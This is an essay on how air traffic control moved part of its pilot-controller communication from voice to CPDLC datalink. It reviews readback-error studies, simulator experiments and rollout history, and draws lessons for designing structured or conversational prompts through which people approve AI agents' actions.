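# From voice to datalink in air traffic control, and what it suggests for approving AI agent actions

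## How controllers and pilots communicate by voice and by datalink

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by giving pilots clearances, which are authorisations to do things such as climb to a certain altitude, fly a certain route or cross a runway. Controllers have long given clearances by voice over the radio, and they still give many that way. Some communication has moved to text messages with fixed wording and fixed replies, sent through a system called controller-pilot data link communications (CPDLC), or "datalink" for short. European rules now require the equipment, with a few exceptions, on aircraft that fly above about 28,500 feet, according to *Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)*, an article in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary.

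Pilots and air traffic controllers have replaced part of their speech with fixed messages sent by datalink, and their experience may help designers decide how people should give permission to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using tools, such as running commands or sending email. In an approval prompt, the agent's software asks a person to allow or refuse a proposed action before it runs. Designers can build that exchange as a structured channel, where messages have set types and fields and replies come from a fixed list, or as a conversational channel, where people ask and permit in free-form speech or writing. The move to datalink is evidence on that choice if we can work out which part of the move had which effect.

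### The voice loop

A controller and all the pilots in one block of airspace share a radio frequency. Everyone hears every transmission, so each message has to start with the name of the aircraft it is for. *Radio and Interphone Communications*, part of the US Federal Aviation Administration's instructions to its controllers, puts the aircraft's call sign first, then the name of the control unit, then the message. Once in contact, the controller can leave out the unit's name.

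The *Manual of Radiotelephony* (2007), published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, gives an example in which the controller says "FASTAIR 345 CLIMB TO FL 240 EXPEDITE UNTIL PASSING FL 180". FL stands for flight level, an altitude in hundreds of feet, so the pilot should climb to about 24,000 feet, and do so quickly until passing about 18,000. The pilot repeats the instruction in a readback, "CLIMBING TO FL 240 EXPEDITING UNTIL PASSING FL 180 FASTAIR 345". The controller compares the readback with the clearance, a check known as the hearback, and corrects any difference at once, and the whole exchange normally takes seconds.

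Pilots must always read back some items. The list in *Read-back or Hear-back*, another SKYbrary article, includes route clearances, permission to enter or cross a runway, and instructions on level, heading and speed. Readbacks are useful because they repeat what the pilot heard. A pilot who heard "two five zero" where the controller said "two four zero" will say "two five zero" out loud, which gives the controller a chance to catch the error, though controllers sometimes miss it.

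On voice radio, ICAO prescribes phrases for routine situations, discourages courtesies, and reserves the word "immediately" for cases where safety requires it. The FAA also prescribes how to pronounce digits, with "tree" for three, "fife" for five and "niner" for nine. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, advises that one transmission should ideally contain no more than three instructions. Because no phrase list covers every situation, ICAO expects pilots and controllers to use plain language when the standard phrases run out, but adds that this is no "licence to chat". They can switch to plain language at any moment without changing equipment.

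### An altitude request by datalink

Before any datalink exchange, the crew logs on and the ground system matches the aircraft's identity against its flight plan. Only one control unit at a time has an active connection, and the aircraft's system rejects messages from any other unit.

ICAO's *Global Operational Data Link (GOLD) Manual* works through a dialogue in which a pilot asks for a higher level. The pilot both proposes the action and carries it out, as an AI agent does. The pilot first sends a downlink, a message from aircraft to controller, that reads REQUEST FL350. The aircraft's system numbers it 8. The controller needs time and sends an uplink, STANDBY, which the ground system numbers 12 and tags as a response to message 8. The request stays open. The controller then sends uplink 13, also tagged to message 8, which has two parts, CLIMB TO FL350 and REPORT MAINTAINING FL350. The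 pilot replies WILCO, short for "will comply", in downlink 9, tagged to message 13, which closes the uplink. When the aircraft levels off, the pilot sends MAINTAINING FL350, which needs no answer.

The numbering ties each answer to its question, whereas on voice controllers and pilots rely on memory and context to do this. ICAO treats the dialogue as technically closed after the WILCO, because every message that requires a reply has one, but as operationally open until the report of FL350 arrives.

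Unlike a spoken readback, a WILCO does not repeat the clearance. A pilot who misread the level as FL360 would send the same reply, and in this dialogue the mistake would show up only in the final report, after the climb. Datalink has a partial substitute for the hearback. According to the Data Communications Implementation Team's *NAS Data Communications Guide* (2025), which advises airlines using the US system, a controller can send CONFIRM ASSIGNED ALTITUDE. The crew answers with the altitude, and the ground computer compares it with the one on record and alerts the controller to a mismatch. The controller has to request this check, whereas a readback comes with every spoken clearance.

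All these messages consist of message elements, which are standard phrases with blanks for the variable parts. Each element has an identifier. In US documents, the climb clearance CLIMB TO AND MAINTAIN (altitude) is UM20 and WILCO is DM0, where UM means uplink message and DM means downlink message. ICAO also labels elements by subject, so its manual lists the pilot's request above as LVLD-1, with "LVL" for level. Most elements correspond to phrases that controllers or pilots already used on the radio. Some elements include a time or place at which the action must start or be complete, which makes the message a conditional clearance.

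Each element also has a response type, which determines the replies the other side can give. A clearance takes WILCO or UNABLE, a question takes AFFIRM or NEGATIVE, and a piece of information takes ROGER.

| Reply | Meaning | Closes the message? |
|---|---|---|
| WILCO | The pilot understands the instruction and will comply | Yes |
| UNABLE | The sender cannot comply | Yes |
| STANDBY | An answer will follow shortly | No |
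| ROGER | The message has arrived | Yes, for information |
| AFFIRM or NEGATIVE | Yes or no to a question | Yes |

The buttons in the cockpit do not always match these words. Boeing aircraft offer ACCEPT and REJECT where Airbus aircraft offer WILCO and UNABLE. Cardosi and Lennertz (2017) point out in *Flight Deck Human Factors Issues for National Airspace System (NAS) En Route* that ACCEPT can send WILCO, ROGER or AFFIRM depending on the message, and that pilots need to know which. On some aircraft the reply buttons appear only after the pilot has paged through the whole message, while others let the pilot answer before reaching the last page.

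A fixed list can also lack the reply someone needs. The FAA's *En Route Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)*, its rules for datalink over land, notes that aircraft with FANS 1/A, a common family of equipment, cannot send UNABLE to a message whose normal reply is ROGER, so a crew that objects has to do so another way.

### Refusing a clearance whole

One message can combine several elements, up to five in ICAO's manual, but the pilot can send only one reply to all of them. A crew that cannot comply with one part must therefore refuse the whole message. In Cardosi and Lennertz's example, a crew told to cross a position at a given altitude and speed must reply UNABLE if it can meet the altitude but not the speed.

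Voice is more flexible because a pilot can refuse just part of an instruction. For the climb to FL 240 quoted earlier, ICAO offers a second possible answer, "UNABLE TO EXPEDITE FASTAIR 345", from which the controller learns which part the pilot cannot carry out. The pilot has not said whether the aircraft is now climbing at a normal rate, but the controller can settle that in the next transmission.

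The same fix is slower on datalink. SKYbrary says a datalink reply can take up to several minutes, compared with a few seconds by voice, and warns that refusing a whole message over one part can prolong the exchange. It advises against combining instructions in one message unless they depend on each other. That seems right. If the controller chose an altitude and a speed together to keep two aircraft apart, complying with only one may be useless or even harmful, so the controller needs an unambiguous refusal. When the instructions are unrelated, refusing the whole message has little benefit and adds another round trip.

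The US ground system applies similar logic to requests from pilots. If a crew asks in one message to descend to FL310 and to fly direct to a point, the system automatically replies UNABLE, because the controller might be able to grant only one of the two. The Data Communications Implementation Team tells crews to send one request at a time. Pilots can attach one of two preset reasons to a request or a refusal, DUE TO WEATHER or DUE TO AIRCRAFT PERFORMANCE. Anything more complicated needs a conversation. Cardosi and Lennertz want crews in US domestic airspace to call the controller by voice as soon as they send UNABLE.

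Silence is not one of the listed replies. If a controller is unsure whether a clearance reached an aircraft over the ocean, the FAA's *Advanced Technologies and Oceanic Procedures (ATOP)* requires the controller to keep protecting the airspace the clearance would use until the crew answers.

### Free text and the LOAD prompt

Datalink also leaves some room for conversation, though less than voice does. Free text is wording that the sender types instead of choosing from the message set. Over the ocean, pilots commonly add it to their messages, while the FAA asks oceanic controllers to use the standard elements as far as possible. In US domestic airspace, the ground system rejects a pilot's free text except in emergency messages. The pilot gets an error message, and the controller never sees what the pilot wrote.

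The FAA forbids controllers over land to put control instructions in free text, and the reply list helps to explain why. The only correct reply to a free-text uplink is ROGER, which acknowledges receipt but doesn't commit the pilot to comply. Much of the free text in the US system is preset wording that the ground system adds automatically, such as REST OF ROUTE UNCHANGED. In early 2025 the Data Communications Implementation Team still listed freehand text from controllers as a future function.

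The LOAD prompt may be the largest practical difference from voice. A crew that receives a new route by voice has to type it into the flight management system, the onboard computer that holds the route and can steer the aircraft along it. With a loadable datalink message, the crew presses LOAD to transfer the route into that computer, which checks that the format is correct and the route fits its navigation database. The pilots then review the result before sending WILCO or UNABLE. The Data Communications Implementation Team wants crews to use the prompt wherever it exists, to avoid typing errors.

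Loading also changes what the pilot agrees to, because the clearance is the loaded route. The screen may show only CLEARED TO LAURN VIA ROUTE CLEARANCE, where LAURN is a point on the map and ROUTE CLEARANCE is a placeholder for the route data. The ground system adds the changed part of the route to these messages as readable text so that the crew can compare it with the loaded route, and the crew should call the controller if the two differ. Crews still have to type in the departure procedure by hand when they load a departure clearance, and a message that loads on one aircraft type may not load on another.

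### Over the ocean and over land

Ordinary aviation radio, VHF, does not reach far out to sea. Beyond its range, pilots and controllers use long-range HF radio or a satellite link, often through a radio operator who takes down the message and passes it on. Datalink replaced this slow relay, and the FAA makes it the primary means of communication for connected aircraft outside VHF coverage but requires a voice backup.

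Over land the pilot can speak to the controller directly, and datalink supplements the radio. The FAA tells domestic controllers not to use datalink for clearances that need immediate or fast action unless voice is unworkable. Cardosi and Lennertz expect domestic crews to read, confer and answer most messages within a minute. One airline, by contrast, told its pilots they could expect a controller's actual answer within ten minutes of a STANDBY. If none came, they were to send a follow-up question from the message set. The domestic system, as then planned, would have rejected that question.

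Habits and conclusions from one setting can therefore fail in the other. A good result over the ocean shows only that datalink compares well with relayed speech. Direct speech is harder to improve on because readback and correction are immediate, and it is also closer to typing back and forth with an AI agent.

### Several changes at once

If crews make fewer mistakes with datalink than with voice, or just different ones, it would be hard to say why, because at least five things changed at once.

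Datalink sends text instead of speech, which removes the problem of accents in a job where many people use English as a second or foreign language. Cardosi and Lennertz describe voice as fast but transient, while a datalink message takes longer to open and read but stays available for the crew to reread. Each message goes to one aircraft rather than over a shared channel. They credit this with ruling out one error, a pilot accepting a clearance meant for another aircraft, but it also means that other crews no longer overhear what is going on around them. Within a cockpit, two pilots who used to hear a clearance at the same moment now each have to read it. Wording was already standardized for voice, but datalink makes it more fixed, with fewer exceptions. Crews can also load some of the data they used to enter by hand.

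Some of these changes matter more than others for AI agents. Someone who approves an agent's actions in a chat window already reads private text that stays on the screen. A structured approval prompt would add fixed wording and fixed replies, and it could tie what the person approves directly to the data the software acts on. If datalink prevents an error because the pilot can reread the message, that is weak evidence for structured prompts over chat, since chat also allows rereading. Errors that come from the reply list or the LOAD prompt are much more relevant to that choice.

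## Voice errors and the case for moving to text

Researchers have measured voice errors by listening to tapes of ordinary radio traffic and comparing what controllers said with what pilots read back. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) examined 47 hours of tape from eight US en route centers, the facilities that handle aircraft cruising between airports. Pilots made 27 readback errors in response to 3,576 clearances, a rate of about 0.8%. Controllers missed three of those errors.

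Errors got past controllers more often in approach control, which handles aircraft on their way into and out of airports, than en route. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) found 81 readback errors among 9,409 clearances, just under 0.9%, and controllers missed 32 of them. In one case the controller gave a heading of 310 and a speed of 210, the pilot swapped the two numbers when reading them back, and the controller did not notice. An undetected readback error occurred about once in 300 clearances on approach and once in 1,200 en route, though the en route figure is based on only three cases, too few to make much of the difference.

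The figures probably understate how often pilots mishear, because a pilot who mishears an altitude and replies only "roger" adds nothing to the error count. Approach pilots fully read back only 60% of the clearances. They repeated part of another 26% and answered 5% with only an acknowledgment, such as "roger" or a click of the microphone. The tapes also came in one-hour pieces from single control positions, so the analysts usually could not tell what happened after an aircraft moved to another controller.

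Longer clearances accounted for a disproportionate share of errors. Cardosi counted the pieces of information that a pilot had to remember, so "turn left heading 090" had two. En route, clearances with five or more pieces made up 4% of the total but led to 26% of the errors. On approach, clearances with four or more pieces accounted for 26% of the readbacks but 51% of the readback errors. However, the approach error rate did not keep rising with length. It was below 1% for one to three pieces, 1.5% for four, 3.6% for five and 0.7% for six. Cardosi and colleagues point out that pilots can predict much of a long approach clearance, which helps them remember it as long as the controller says what they expect.

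A broader definition of error gives a much higher rate. *An analysis of air traffic controller-pilot miscommunication in the NextGen environment* (Skaltsas, Rakas and Karlaftis, 2013) modeled messages from 42 half-hour recordings of en route traffic. It found 382 miscommunications in 7,965 messages, or 4.8%, according to a summary in *Flightcrew Human Factors in Message Complexity and Clearance Negotiation* (Cardosi and Lennertz, 2022). Of these, 43% were mishearings and 31% were failures to respond. In most of the rest, controllers called aircraft that had not yet checked in or had already switched to another frequency. Cardosi's en route tapes give a similar rate, about 5%, if we add the 1.4% of clearances that pilots asked to hear again and the 3% that they never acknowledged.

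It is less clear what makes a long message hard. Rakas and Yang (2007) appear to have studied the same 42 recordings in *Analysis of Multiple Open Message Transactions and Controller-Pilot Miscommunications*. Messages that went wrong lasted 3.46 seconds on average, against 2.94 seconds for the others, but the number of elements in a message made no difference in their model. Long written approval requests might also be hard to follow, although rereading should help.

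### One frequency for everyone

Only one person can usefully talk on a radio frequency at a time. When two people transmit together, one or both messages may be lost. A microphone that is stuck on blocks everyone. One did so for two and a half minutes on one of the 1996 tapes, and in the confusion the wrong aircraft accepted a clearance.

The approach tapes contained seven such wrong-aircraft cases, and controllers caught all of them. In one, a controller told flight 203 to turn ten degrees left and descend to 11,000 feet, and flight 785 of the same airline read the instruction back. In 79 milder cases, the pilot answered with a different call sign from the one the controller had used, and 53% of these mismatches went uncorrected, apparently without harm. Datalink removes most of this confusion, but it doesn't help when the controller picks the wrong aircraft.

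Errors also take up airtime on frequencies that are already busy. Rakas and Yang transcribed an exchange in which a controller told a flight to contact the next controller on 123.77. The pilot read back 132.77, the controller repeated 123.77, and the pilot then read it back correctly. The exchange took only about ten seconds, but it needed four transmissions when two should have been enough.

Frequency changes like this one are the most obvious candidates for datalink. Every aircraft needs a new frequency when it passes from one controller to the next, the instruction is mostly digits, and it is rarely urgent. Eleven of the 27 errors on Cardosi's en route tapes involved radio frequencies. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City* (2017) covers routine traffic at the center where the FAA planned to start en route datalink. Frequency changes were the largest category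 of transmissions there and produced most of the readback errors.

Skaltsas and colleagues conclude that sending routine messages as data could reduce both errors and congestion. That is plausible, but all their evidence comes from voice. Cardosi and Lennertz object that a model built only on voice traffic would be a misleading guide to datalink errors, because datalink clearances are different in kind from spoken ones.

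The saving in airtime also depends on which message controllers use to hand off a flight. The FAA had planned to send MONITOR messages, which tell the pilot to switch to the new frequency and listen. But ALPA's *FAA En Route Domestic CPDLC*, a briefing from the US airline pilots' union, told crews that testing had uncovered procedural issues and that controllers would use CONTACT for the time being. After a CONTACT message, the pilot still has to check in by voice, so the handoff still takes some airtime.

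Congestion, blocked transmissions and pilots acting on clearances meant for other aircraft all result from many aircraft sharing one radio channel. A private chat with an AI agent has none of these problems, so they are not a reason to prefer structured prompts to chat, even though they may well be the largest part of the case for datalink.

### The Kansas City baseline

*Analysis of Reportable Events in Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control Center* (Cardosi, Lennertz and Yost, 2017) records how often things went wrong before en route datalink arrived. It covers 1,761 mandatory occurrence reports, which controllers file about suspected unsafe events, from March 2013 to April 2015. Most did not involve human error. Of the total, 564 described emergencies such as mechanical failures, 518 described problems with air traffic control equipment, and 670 involved pilot or controller error.

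Nearly 70% of the 670 reports described a loss of communication, in which a controller could not reach an aircraft as expected. The median duration was 17 minutes among reports that gave a precise figure. Only 55 reports gave a cause. The cause was mechanical trouble in 24% of these, the controller never issuing the new frequency in 22%, and the controller issuing the wrong one in 14%.

Another 198 reports concerned aircraft that strayed from their assigned altitude, route or speed, entered airspace they should not have, or came too close to other aircraft. The analysts judged that datalink could have mitigated 43 of these, or 22%. They counted events that involved at least one of a set of errors, such as a bad readback, a clearance taken by the wrong aircraft, or a climb through the assigned altitude.

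One of the 43 shows how a readback can fail even when the pilot repeats the number correctly. An aircraft at 16,000 feet had asked to climb to 40,000. The controller told it to fly heading 280. The pilot read back "2-8-0", mistook the number for an altitude and began to climb, while another aircraft was coming the other way at 17,000 feet. The two aircraft lost their required separation. A datalink message, like any written message, would have shown the word HEADING next to the number.

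The analysts also examined 43 pilot deviations that the FAA had investigated in more depth, usually by interviewing the pilot. They judged that datalink could have mitigated 36 of the 43, or 84% (one line of their report gives 77%). Some of these deviations came from expectation bias, hearing or reading what one expects instead of what was sent. One pilot descended after the controller asked a question that began "If I give you lower". Another climbed after hearing "Standby for higher". Both pilots mistook talk about a possible clearance for the clearance itself, an error someone could also make in a loosely worded chat with an AI agent.

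These percentages are judgments about what might have happened, and the 84% is generous. The analysts counted 20 of the 21 deviations involving a loss of communication, leaving out only a case where the pilot had fallen asleep. But in many of those cases datalink would have shortened the silence rather than prevented it, by giving the pilot a written record of the right frequency or the controller another way to reach the pilot. In four of them the pilot read the frequency back correctly and then apparently switched to a different one. A text message does not stop a pilot from misdialing unless the aircraft can load the frequency directly into the radio.

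The estimate also assumes that the aircraft has datalink and the crew uses it properly. But 58% of the pilot deviations involved general aviation, which includes most private flying, and datalink is much less common there than on airliners. Most importantly, the method can only count errors that datalink would remove, not those it could introduce. Nobody at Kansas City could yet misread a datalink clearance or load one incorrectly, so the reports contain no such errors to subtract from the benefit.

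Cardosi and colleagues acknowledged this. They called for the same analysis after datalink arrived, partly to check for new kinds of error, and warned that other changes in the airspace would still complicate the comparison. If the FAA has published that follow-up, it is hard to find.

The FAA (2024) credited one of its two domestic datalink services with preventing more than 316,570 readback errors and the other with preventing more than 1.8 million. Prevented errors can't be observed, so these figures presumably come from multiplying the number of datalink messages by an assumed voice error rate. They are also weak evidence about safety, because controllers on the tapes caught most readback errors within seconds. A fair test would compare the errors that affected an aircraft's flight path before and after datalink was introduced, including errors that only datalink makes possible.

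### From the Pacific to US domestic airspace

Datalink started over the oceans, where it replaced relayed voice messages. In June 1995 a Qantas Boeing 747 flew from Sydney to Los Angeles with the first certified version of the equipment, and datalink came into use over the North Atlantic in the next several years.

Adoption over land took much longer. The FAA began a domestic service at Miami in 2002 but shelved its plans for a national one the following year. The European Commission adopted a datalink requirement in 2009, then moved the deadline for aircraft from 2015 to 2020 after trouble with dropped connections. The British regulator has been considering mandating datalink to reduce the number and complexity of radio calls, according to *Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC) growing pains*, an article from CHIRP, the UK's confidential aviation safety reporting program.

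The second American attempt at datalink began on the ground. Departure clearances were a good first use because they can be long and a parked crew has time to read them. PASS (2015), a union that represents FAA technicians, expected the first tower service to open at Salt Lake City in August 2015. According to its *In-Service Decision Briefing* (2020), the FAA finished the first 55 airports 29 months ahead of schedule.

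En route service began in 2019 and has gone more slowly. Aviation Week's *Checklist* reported that, after pandemic delays, the FAA could complete the nationwide rollout by the end of 2022. In December 2024 the FAA still listed completing the rollout as a task for itself and the airlines. Airline and industry representatives worried that a later set of functions would be delayed until the end of 2029. The Data Communications Implementation Team wrote in February 2025 that deployment of en route services had begun at "key en route sites".

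By 2026 the remaining work included a fuller set of messages, such as holding instructions and permission to deviate around weather. The *Data Comm Program Monthly Operators Newsletter* (2026), from L3Harris, the FAA's main contractor, mapped where these were available in July. The July list of messages also included free-text advisories, which were not on L3Harris' February list.

None of these services replaces the radio, because a controller who sees two aircraft converging can't wait to find out whether a crew has opened a message. Cardosi and colleagues expected quick voice contact with pilots to remain critical to safety after datalink arrived. They also reported a worry about MONITOR, under which pilots switch to a new frequency without checking in by voice. A check-in call adds to radio congestion, but it confirms that the pilot's radio works and is on the right channel, in case the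 controller later needs to reach the pilot urgently.

### Repairing voice instead

Some fixes that might have let aviation keep voice need no new equipment, but they rely on busy people remembering to follow them. In 1993, Cardosi advised putting no more than four pieces of information in an unexpected en route transmission. The 1996 study recommended that pilots read back the full clearance with their full call sign whenever practical, but controllers are often already thinking about the next message while a pilot reads back the last one.

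Software could do some of the listening for them. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, used a language model to compare each instruction with its readback. Their system classifies each exchange as a correct, incorrect, incomplete or non-standard readback, or as not a readback. It also explains any mismatch and proposes a corrected readback. It classified 91.05% of test exchanges correctly and fixed 96.63% of the faulty readbacks.

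The test was easier than work in a real control room in two ways. Real readback errors are scarce, so the researchers made most of their faulty examples by altering correct readbacks from Chinese air traffic. Trained controllers had also typed up the recordings, so the system did not have to recognize accented speech over a noisy radio.

Another difficulty is that real errors are rare, so most alarms could be false. Suppose such a system judges 91% of readbacks correctly, whether they are right or wrong, and pilots make an error in 0.8% of them. In 10,000 readbacks, it would catch about 73 of the 80 errors and raise nearly 900 false alarms. There could be fewer false alarms, since some of the system's mistakes may be confusions between two kinds of faulty readback. Still, controllers would probably learn to ignore an alarm that is wrong twelve times out of thirteen. Deng and colleagues note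 that an earlier European project, which tested readback checking on en route traffic in Iceland, faced the same trade-off between catching errors and limiting false alarms.

Other software also checks what the aircraft does. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (Luvini, Longo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that converts radio calls into a timed record, adds surveillance data, and tests the result against rules drawn from ICAO procedures. One rule might require a pilot to read back a descent instruction within a set number of seconds. On real traffic, the system scored 0.85 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of violations it found with the share of its alarms that were correct.

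The researchers also fed it reconstructions of two fatal accidents, the midair collision over Überlingen in 2002 and a takeoff from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. In both, it flagged the deviations that investigators had identified some time before impact. A readback checker alone could not have done this, because the problem at Lexington was the runway the crew actually used. In a similar case from the Kansas City reports, a pilot read back an altitude correctly but then flew past it while distracted by an electrical problem.

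This makes the case for repairing voice stronger than it was when most of the decisions about datalink were made. A checker that works well enough on live radio could catch many misheard clearances while keeping the speed of speech. It would not relieve congestion or prevent blocked transmissions, though, and every alarm would probably lead to another call on the same frequency. Controllers can also use both repaired voice and datalink. A system that compares clearances with flight paths would be useful for datalink too, and easier to build, because it would receive the assigned altitude as data instead of extracting it from speech.

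## Simulator experiments comparing voice and datalink

Tapes of voice traffic show how often pilots mishear clearances, but not how often they would misread them. In a simulator, researchers can send crews similar clearances by radio and by text, time the replies, and include faulty clearances that would be dangerous on a real flight. They can also study separately some of the changes that came with datalink.

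*Data Link Communication Between Controllers and Pilots* (Kerns, 1990) reviewed these experiments and found that voice and datalink together consistently did better than either alone, though many questions were still open. Kerns also treated the value of datalink as dependent on the setting, the procedures and the design of the equipment, so a result from one simulator may not hold in another.

Pilots' preferences differed between experiments. Waller and Lohr (1989) tested datalink in *A Piloted Simulation Study of Data Link ATC Message Exchange*. According to Fan (1999), in *Performance Study of Flight Deck Interface Systems*, the pilots liked it because the cockpit was quieter and communication seemed to take less work. Two decades after Waller and Lohr's study, pilots with a different task strongly preferred voice.

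### Length and memory

McGann, Lozito and Corker (1992), in *Cockpit Data Link Displays*, tested how well pilots retain written clearances. Pilots looked at a clearance for 10 to 15 seconds and then had to recall it, recognize it, or say whether a value in it matched the one in an earlier clearance. The researchers tried four text layouts, with and without a distracting task, and found no significant difference between the layouts in pilots' speed or accuracy.

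Accuracy did depend on how much information a message held. The messages held two to five pieces, and Cardosi and Lennertz report that accuracy fell significantly from two pieces to three and again from three to four. It was equally poor at four and five. Longer clearances had also led to a disproportionate share of the errors on the voice tapes.

This looks more like a limit on memory than on reading, because the pilots answered after the text had disappeared. In a cockpit the message stays available, which Helleberg and Wickens count among the advantages of datalink because it reduces the load on working memory and lets pilots finish a demanding task before they reply. The experiment therefore probably overstates how much message length hurts a crew that rereads, but it may be a fair guide to a crew that reads once and then acts from memory. Cardosi and Lennertz know of no other study of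 length and performance for datalink clearances. None of the four layouts resembled the displays that airliners later used.

### Negotiating a route around a storm

In *An Examination of Selected Datacom Options for the Near-Term Implementation* (2011), Johnson, Lachter and colleagues compared voice and datalink in a task where pilots made most of the requests. Eight two-person crews of airline pilots flew toward Louisville with a line of storms in their way. Four retired controllers took turns managing a sector with about twelve aircraft. There were 32 scenarios of 20 minutes each. The pilots were responsible for avoiding weather and the controllers for keeping aircraft apart, so they had to agree on a route.

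Each crew flew some scenarios with only voice, some with FANS and some with ACARS. FANS let pilots send a proposed route straight from the flight management system and load the controller's answer into it. ACARS is a text system that airlines use to exchange messages with their crews. With ACARS, pilots typed their requests as free text and had to enter any new route from the controller by hand.

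Pilots started 304 of the 427 negotiations. Controllers took one to two minutes longer to answer a datalink request than a spoken one. Crews were much quicker to answer controllers, taking a few seconds longer with FANS than by voice and generally less than a minute longer with ACARS. With only four controllers, some of these differences fell just short of statistical significance.

Most of the controllers' delay seems to have come from how they worked rather than from the equipment. They dealt with a spoken request at once, because otherwise they had to remember it or write it down. Datalink requests went into a list, and controllers answered them in whatever order suited the traffic, for example taking an aircraft about to leave the sector first. Crews still waiting could not tell whether anyone had seen their requests. Thirteen of the sixteen pilots complained about response times with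 ACARS, and seven with FANS. Several said a prompt acknowledgment would have removed much of their concern, even if the clearance came later.

Pilots rated voice best and ACARS worst on all twelve statements that allowed a ranking, and they reported the least workload with voice. The controllers disagreed with each other. One rated datalink better on eight of fifteen criteria and voice better on none, while another did exactly the reverse.

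Johnson and colleagues had told participants not to use the radio with datalink aircraft unless safety required it, but participants still used it in about 40% of the negotiations that controllers started with ACARS aircraft, and in a larger share of those that pilots started.

Controllers rejected a relatively high share of the requests that pilots made by voice. Johnson and colleagues suggest that spoken requests were less precise, or that controllers found it easy to offer an alternative. If the second explanation is right, the refusals reflect how easy it was to negotiate by voice and should not be counted as a disadvantage.

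Despite the slower negotiations, extra distance, number of route changes and time off the planned route did not differ significantly between voice, FANS and ACARS. However, noise in the data could easily hide a real difference. Aircraft were more than a nautical mile off their planned routes over 25% of the time, partly because controllers mixed up the similar procedures for the three kinds of equipment.

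Comparing FANS with ACARS is more useful for approving AI agent actions than comparing either with voice, because FANS and ACARS both use text. Pilots preferred FANS, which had fixed messages, to ACARS, which relied on typing. But Johnson and colleagues attributed the slow ACARS replies to typing, since crews had to key in a route before they could judge it. That is good evidence for loading data automatically, but little evidence about fixed wording. Someone chatting with an agent has a proper keyboard and rarely has to copy coordinates from one screen to another.

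Johnson and colleagues also deliberately made the storm task hard to handle by datalink, because they wanted to expose problems. They think the benefits that other studies found, mostly where controllers started the exchange, are probably real. They report that Groce and Boucek had found by 1987 that pilots rejected datalink for avoiding weather because those clearances are so urgent.

Two more papers from 2011, by Brandt and colleagues and by Battiste and colleagues, add little independent evidence for the preference for voice. Brandt's paper reports ratings from the same simulation as Johnson's. Battiste's shares five authors with Johnson's and covers the same two datalink systems, so it may describe that simulation too. Cardosi and Lennertz summarize Battiste's result as a preference for voice among controllers, which is hard to reconcile with the even split that Johnson and colleagues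 reported. They add that the participants knew voice better and so felt more comfortable with it.

### Refusing a clearance by text

Datalink did better when crews were the ones answering. In *Flight Deck Procedural Guidelines for Datalink Trajectory Negotiation* (2008), Mueller and Lozito put six crews in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with real FANS equipment. Each crew flew four cruise scenarios of about 40 minutes and received ten to fourteen datalink messages in each. There was no voice group for comparison. The researchers deliberately put a problem in three quarters of the messages, such as a climb the aircraft was too heavy to make, a route through a storm or a long detour. Crews could accept, refuse, or refuse and type a counterproposal.

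The median reply took 34 seconds for a change of radio frequency, 51 seconds for a simple climb and 64 seconds for a new route. These times included printing, because five of the six crews printed each message and read it on paper. In an earlier study with five crews, who did not print, the median replies were 12 to 18 seconds faster. Sending a clearance as two message elements instead of one did not significantly change the reply time.

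Refusing a clearance took little longer than accepting one. Mueller and Lozito compared the reasons for refusing across 102 clearances, and only two of these took more than two minutes to answer, the limit then being considered for real operations. A typed counterproposal added about 20 seconds for altitude changes and 30 seconds for route changes. The text averaged only 14 to 19 characters, and typing did not seem to account for all the extra time. Mueller and Lozito think much of it went into deciding what to propose.

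Crews switched to voice for 7 of 148 messages, or just under 5%, always because weather or traffic seemed to need immediate attention. This is a share of messages, although Cardosi and Lennertz describe it as fewer than 5% of crews. There were six crews, so a single crew would be 17%.

Mueller and Lozito's crews managed with text while Johnson's pilots kept using the radio, and the main difference is probably who had to answer. A crew in cruise has time to deal with a message, while a controller with a dozen aircraft puts it in a queue. An agent's user could be in either position, so the delay in answering will depend heavily on what else they are doing. It could be just as long in a chat window as in a structured prompt.

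The researchers also sent each crew two or three clearances with a technical error, such as a climb to an altitude below the aircraft. The crews caught every error except one. In that case, the crew had asked to go 25 nautical miles left of course to avoid weather, and the reply cleared them to go right. The crew did not notice and flew left.

That miss may be more informative than the successes. A climb to a lower altitude is obviously wrong, but a right turn was a sensible clearance that did not match the request. The crew apparently read what they expected, and the fixed wording may have made this easier because the reply differed by only one word from the approval they wanted. Unlike a WILCO, a spoken readback could have exposed the mistake.

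### Whether a reason helps

About a quarter of the messages included a reason, either DUE TO TRAFFIC or DUE TO AIRSPACE RESTRICTION. The median reply was four seconds faster with a reason, but the difference was not significant, and crews were no more or less likely to object. Crews still said they always wanted to know the reason. Mueller and Lozito recommend adding one to every clearance because it adds no work for the controller.

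The experiment was small, and it measured crews' speed and willingness to object, not whether they made better decisions. It therefore doesn't show that explanations are useless to pilots or anyone else who has to approve an action. A good explanation should lead people to refuse more of the bad proposals and fewer of the good ones, which could leave the overall refusal rate unchanged. It might also slow them down by giving them something to think about. The explanations in this experiment were labels of only a few words. A crew that read DUE TO TRAFFIC did not learn where the traffic was or whether a smaller turn would have avoided it.

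Pilots and people who approve agent actions also differ in authority. The pilots told the researchers that they had to treat any message from air traffic control as important, whether or not it came with a reason. Someone approving an agent's action is closer to the controller's position, since the agent is asking, and should not start by assuming the request is justified.

In the same experiment, crews refused only 26% of the large heading changes, which turned them 50 to 90 degrees away from their planned route. They never refused a descent rate, even at 3,000 feet per minute, because they supposed the controller must have an excellent reason. One crew bound for Frankfurt did not notice that its new route was too long for the aircraft to get there. A user who trusts an agent as much as these pilots trusted controllers might approve equally bad proposals, and a short label would probably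 not prevent it.

### Voice and datalink together

Later experiments complicate Kerns's conclusion that combining voice and datalink works best. Johnson and colleagues summarize two of them, by McGann, Morrow and colleagues (1998) and by Lozito and colleagues (2003). Under time pressure, crews who received some messages by voice and some by datalink did not get the full advantage of either. When a spoken message and a text message arrived close together, pilots asked for more clarification of the spoken one and had to go back to the log more often for the written one.

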